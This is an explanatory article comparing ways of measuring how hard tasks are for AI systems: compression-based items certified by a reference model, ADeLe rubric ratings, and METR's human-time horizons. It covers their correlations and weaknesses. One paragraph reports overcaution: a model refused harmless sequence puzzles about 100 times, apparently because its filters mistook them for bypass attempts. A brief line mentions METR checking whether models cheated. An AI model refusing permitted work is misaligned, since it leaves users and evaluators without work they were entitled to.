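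Of 151 items, 107 were valid, 71 of those survived the check for rivals, and Qwen3-14B certified 51. Twelve other language models then took the test, from the small Qwen2.5-1.5B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw the opening terms without any description and had to give the next five, all correct, in each of three attempts. Their success rates fell steadily with difficulty:

| Difficulty in bits | 0–50 | 50–100 | 100–150 | 150–190 | Above 190 |
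|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 19 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Success of all twelve models | 82% | 50% | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Success of the six strongest | 98% | 67% | 65% | 37% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and average success was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. Ten of the twelve models also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks with item response theory. For these ten, the rank correlation between the index and the models' abilities (the 50% points of their fitted curves) was +0.76. These correlations are good evidence that the calculated difficulties reflect how hard the tasks are for the models, because the difficulties were calculated without using any of the models' answers.

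GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380 bits. He calls the range between them a "supra-intelligence window", where a small model can certify items that the strongest model tested mostly fails.

### How much the results depend on the method

Hernández-Orallo added 102 artificial successes at difficulty zero, twice the number of real items, so that every fitted curve would start near 1. Varying the number of added points from none to twice as many moved each ability by only 6 bits at most. Without the added points, GPT-5.6 Sol's window would start at 197 bits.

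Missing answers are a larger concern, because the test counts them as failures. On the 71 items that survived the check for rivals, GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens without answering in 73 of 213 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 50. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 times, possibly because its safety filters misclassified cryptic sequences as attempts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo then let a fallback model answer the requests that Anthropic's models refused, so about two fifths of the replies scored as Fable 5.1's came from another model. Before this change, Anthropic's models had refused at least once on eight of the ten hardest items, so refusals could have caused part of the fall in success. But excluding the remaining non-answers did not change the correlation of −0.79, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every time.

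Much simpler measures predict success nearly as well as Levin complexity. The number of characters in the simplest full statement of the rule has a correlation of −0.70 with success. Running time adds almost nothing, since the correlation for the description term alone is within 0.01 of that for the full measure. Hernández-Orallo replies that Levin complexity does better on harder items, where it matters most. Among the harder half of the items, its correlation with the success of the six strongest models is −0.48, against −0.31 for the number of characters in the original rule. He also expects running time to matter more in longer, interactive tasks. But the measure uses the logarithm of running time, so even a million tokens would add only 20 bits.

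The check for rivals missed three flawed items among the 51. In one, the rule uses the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, but the five terms shown all come from numbers below 10, so they give no evidence that the rule drops the other digits. Removing the three items strengthens the correlation to −0.84, but Hernández-Orallo looked for them after seeing the results, so the original figure is safer to quote.

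### The hardest items

Only ten items lie above 190 bits, and one lies above 303. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten in most of its attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 3% to 56% for its true rate. The data therefore cannot establish that its true success rate in this range is below one third.

The order of these items is also unreliable. The six strongest models solved a 237-bit item in 78% of their attempts and a 242-bit item in 61%, but none of the twelve models ever solved the 192-bit item. The two easy items have high values because the descriptions that worked for Qwen3-14B spelled out whole lists, such as the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, which the stronger models could recall.

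Hernández-Orallo answers that such errors can only overestimate an item's difficulty for the reference machine, because the search may miss a simpler description. A longer search did reduce both of these values. The twelve models answered the other eight items correctly in at most 19% of their attempts. Six of those items involve at least five operations, which suggests that they are hard because of the reasoning and not because Qwen3-14B lacks knowledge.

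For example, the rule for one 201-bit item starts with the numbers 1 and 3, prints the smaller as the symbol of the chemical element with that atomic number, replaces that number with its double (wrapping round at 118), and repeats. GPT-5.6 Sol found the doubling but missed that there are two numbers, and failed all three attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded every time. The item may be easier than its calculated difficulty implies, because the models saw 60 terms, enough to notice that each block of eight appears twice.

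### The choice of reference machine

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with the smaller Qwen3-8B and with Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model about the size of Qwen3-14B. For each machine, he gives the difficulties at which GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve crosses two thirds and one third. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its 50% point lies halfway between those two difficulties.

| Reference machine | Certified items | Correlation of difficulty with success | Hardest item (bits) | GPT-5.6 Sol at 2/3 | GPT-5.6 Sol at 1/3 | GPT-5.6 Sol at 50% |
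|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | −0.79 | 380 | 129 | 190 | about 160 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | −0.53 | 190 | 194 | 283 | about 239 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | −0.72 | 187 | 125 | 178 | about 152 |

The same model thus has an ability of 160, 239 or 152 bits. The 239-bit figure is an extrapolation, 49 bits beyond the hardest item that Qwen3-8B could certify. The strongest models scored at least 80% in every bin of that machine's items, so the data don't show where their curves would cross 50%. The range above GPT-5.6 Sol is also wide only under Qwen3-14B. It runs from 178 to 187 bits under Phi-4-reasoning and doesn't exist under Qwen3-8B.

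In reply, Hernández-Orallo argues that the machines measure the same quantity in different units, like two temperature scales that share an absolute zero. The twelve models' abilities under any two machines correlate at 0.985 or higher, and the lines relating them pass close to zero. Abilities under Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B. The rankings also agree closely, with correlations from 0.92 to 0.99. Two very weak models near zero contribute to this pattern. Without them, the correlations are still 0.94 to 0.98, but the position of the zero is much less certain.

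A change of units cannot explain why the difficulty of individual items differs between machines. The difficulty of the reversed months is 50 bits under Qwen3-14B and 128 under Phi-4-reasoning, although the two machines give similar abilities overall. Another item is 12 bits under the first and 103 under the second, and a third is 97 and 12. The choice of machine therefore affects the shape of a curve more than the ranking of models. Hernández-Orallo suggests giving each item the lowest difficulty that any of several machines finds. This kept the correlation at −0.79 on 62 items, but the ten hardest could not be checked this way because only Qwen3-14B certified them.

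Each machine's successes also correlate more strongly with its own difficulties than with another machine's. On 28 items that both larger machines certified, the correlation for Qwen3-14B was −0.51 with its own difficulties and −0.33 with those of Phi-4-reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning showed a smaller bias of the same kind, and the twelve other models showed almost none. Hernández-Orallo therefore keeps reference machines out of the main comparison.

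### Short rules that are hard to discover

A rule can be short and quick to run but nearly impossible to infer from its output. For example, the rule "take the first byte of a standard hash of each number" fits on one line, but its output looks random. Such an item would count as easy by its Levin complexity, even though every agent would fail it.

No such item entered C-test ONE, because the reference machines could not run code or work out a hash unaided, and so could not certify one. Hernández-Orallo also proposes a warning sign: a description that takes few bits to encode, and no fewer after the model has seen the sequence. Four of the 51 items show this sign, but the models solved three of them in 58% to 86% of attempts. He does not want to delete items merely because every model fails them, since that would make difficulty depend on the population again, and a stronger model may yet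 find the pattern. If a reference machine could run code, it could certify hash items, and the test would then need a reliable way to exclude them.

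## Difficulty set by rubrics or by human working time

The third source of difficulty is a human standard. People or a language model rate each item using a written rubric, or difficulty is measured by the time that skilled people take to do the task. Neither method uses AI systems' results on the tasks, so the difficulties stay the same when new systems appear.

### Demand levels

The most developed rubric method is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. It has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an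 item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is high if the item is unlikely to have appeared online or in textbooks. Volume is the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Ten easy additions graded as a single item have more volume than one addition but require no more quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

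Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above" and gives three example items for each level. In a classic psychological test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues want the levels to be evenly spaced and to mean the same thing on every scale. They aim for each level to divide the share of people who would succeed by about ten. An item is at level 3 if a sample of 1,000 people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it, but a sample of 100 does not. Roughly 0.3% to 3% of people can answer such an item. However, the researchers relied on education statistics and their own judgement and did not test samples of people, so nobody knows whether the spacing is even. Uneven spacing would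 not change the order of the models' 50% points on one ability, but it could make a model look better at logic than at social reasoning when it is not.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. To check these, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items on each scale, with three people rating each item. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good, their agreement with each other averaged 0.83 before discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus they reached afterwards averaged 0.86 and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. Raters who had not worked on the project might agree less.

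GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so its mistakes as a rater might coincide with its mistakes as a test-taker. Zhou and colleagues report an average correlation of only −0.06 between GPT-4o's disagreements with the human consensus and its wrong answers. However, five of the 18 correlations in that average, some positive and some negative, are larger than chance would usually produce with 50 items. Better evidence against this concern is that predictions of success became only slightly less accurate when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4o as the rater.

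### One curve for each ability

Most items demand several abilities at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one was lacking. Items that demand only one ability are very rare, and a test with every combination of levels would need 6<sup>19</sup> items, or about 600 trillion. Zhou and colleagues instead use what they call dominant slices:

1. Choose an ability and a level *l*.
2. Keep the items rated exactly *l* on that ability and no higher than *l* on any other scale.
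3. Calculate the share of these items that the model answered correctly.
4. Repeat for each level from 1 to 5 and fit a logistic curve to the results.

For example, the researchers describe three items at level 2 for identifying relevant information. They keep the first because it has no demand above level 2. They exclude the second, which has a demand at level 3, and the third, a medical question that requires level 5 knowledge of applied sciences. If they had kept the medical question, a model without the medical knowledge would have appeared bad at identifying relevant information.

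The fit gives each level equal weight, except that levels with fewer than 100 items count for less. It also includes an artificial point with a success rate of zero at level 20, which carries half the total weight. The model's ability is the area under the fitted curve. This area is almost the same as the level where the curve crosses 50% if the curve starts near 1, but the two can differ for weak models. For example, a curve with a steepness of 0.5 that crosses 50% at level 2 starts at only 0.73 and has an area of about 2.6.

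For Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model from 2024, about 3,785 items remained in the slice for knowledge of natural sciences. The model answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that including each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times would lower the average below 40% but leave the curve unchanged.

The curve still depends on which items the test contains, because the slices limit the other demands without holding them constant. The other demands can be no higher than 1 at level 1, but as high as 5 at level 5. If difficult science questions tend to require difficult logic, a model that knows all the science but reasons poorly will have a falling curve for science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the slices depend on how the demands correlate in their test. Multidimensional item response theory can fit several abilities together, but it requires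 an assumption they preferred not to make about how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

The scale is also weak at the top. The test has few good items at level 5, and the strongest of the 15 models still answered many of them correctly, so some abilities are above 5. For those abilities, the data stop before the curve falls to 50%, and the estimate depends heavily on the artificial zero at level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the top level into levels 5 to 10.

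The curves also reflect how much text a model is allowed to generate. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved markedly in models trained to reason at length. But those models could use 16,384 tokens per answer and the others only 2,000, so part of the difference may be due to the higher limit.

### Predicting success on new items

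The ratings can also predict whether a model will answer a new item correctly. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict success from the 19 ratings. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings of the question, and with a small Llama model fine-tuned on the question's text. The table shows how well each predictor separates successes from failures, on the measure Ge and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, is in brackets.

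| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned model at separating successes from failures, although the probabilities predicted from them are more accurate. Their advantage is larger on unfamiliar benchmarks. Even there, accuracy fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o and from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, a stronger model for which few of the available items were difficult.

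Much simpler ratings do nearly as well on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 without a rubric. This rating scored 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks, where the full set of rubrics did only about 0.05 better. Six of the 19 ratings scored 0.742, almost the same as the full set, although the researchers picked those six after seeing which mattered most. They argue against dropping the others because different ratings matter for different families of models, so a short list chosen for today's models and benchmarks might work badly for later ones. The full set also gives a possible reason for each failure, unlike a single difficulty rating.

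An evaluator can also compare abilities with demands directly. In an example from the preprint, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives a formula for this comparison that applies the logistic function to each ability minus its demand and averages the results. In this example, the four values are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Without the formula's term for guessing, their geometric mean is 0.52, so the formula predicts that the model is slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. The three abilities that exceed their demands partly offset the one that falls short. The best version of the formula still scored 0.757 without training a predictor, but its calibration error was about ten times that of the random forest.

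### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, places tasks on one scale without a rubric, by how long each takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed this scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because individual benchmarks saturate quickly and offer no common measure for models as different as GPT-2 and o1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

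Each AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human working time, *β* is the steepness of the agent's curve, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. This is an agent characteristic curve with ln *t* as the difficulty and ln *h* as the ability. Kwa and colleagues credit item response theory as the inspiration, but they measure difficulty in advance instead of estimating it from the agents' results. METR can therefore fit each agent's curve separately.

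The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

$$h_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR (2026) calculated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These give a *β* of about 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 37% of thirty-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

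A model's horizon also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of tasks, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated.

Using a larger set of tasks released in January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older set. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue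 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How precise the horizons are

The roughly 230 tasks in the earlier set take humans from one second to less than 30 hours. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 is still at a 37% success rate at 30 hours, so METR never observed the part where the model nearly always fails. A few tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the public tasks, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

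The logistic shape can also make a better model look worse. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Without those failures on easy tasks, the curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% earlier.

METR tried several other curve shapes. The one that best predicted results on held-out groups of tasks used the same steepness for all agents and put the 50% horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes. This suggests that the steepness of an individual agent's curve, which is meant to show the agent's generality, is mostly noise in these data.

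The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times are the most likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. One correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR considers its size very uncertain.

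*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) objects that METR treats the human times as exact and ignores the people who tried a task and failed. Including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. METR had already listed both problems in March. It argued that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly leave its estimates within their confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two each way, and that the choice of tasks matters more.

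### When human difficulty misleads

Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's model to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing plots of difficulty against human time along with the horizons.

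Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate at that length therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks that are easy for it and tasks that are impossible for it. METR calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model.

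The best-known evidence of this mismatch comes from older models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) that larger models still failed some tasks that people find easy. Later models still do this occasionally, as METR saw on very short tasks in March 2026. An item that looks easy may make a high demand on another ADeLe scale, which would partly explain these failures. But GPT-4o also failed some items whose main demand both it and the human raters had rated at level 3 or lower. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these items may have had other demands close to the limit of the model's abilities.

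The two methods also treat length differently. ADeLe's volume scale is close to METR's horizontal axis, but it is only one of 18 scales, and it includes the extra time that many small steps take. METR tries to exclude tasks that are long for this reason, and treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Working time also doesn't measure how much judgement a task requires. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In one task from the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

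### Forecasting a new task

To predict an agent's success on a new task from its time horizon, an evaluator has to estimate how long a person would need for the task. If the estimate is four hours, the curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 66% chance of success. But if the estimate is off by up to a factor of four, the true length could be anywhere from 1 to 16 hours, and the chance of success anywhere from 82% to 46%. The forecast also assumes that the task resembles METR's software tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizons.

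With ADeLe, the evaluator needs only the text of the task and a language model to rate it, and the ratings show which ability the tested system is likely to lack. But Zhou and colleagues tested the method's predictions on text questions with definite answers that an automatic grader could check, so their accuracy figures are not evidence that it would work for a four-hour programming project, in which an agent uses tools and can correct its own mistakes.
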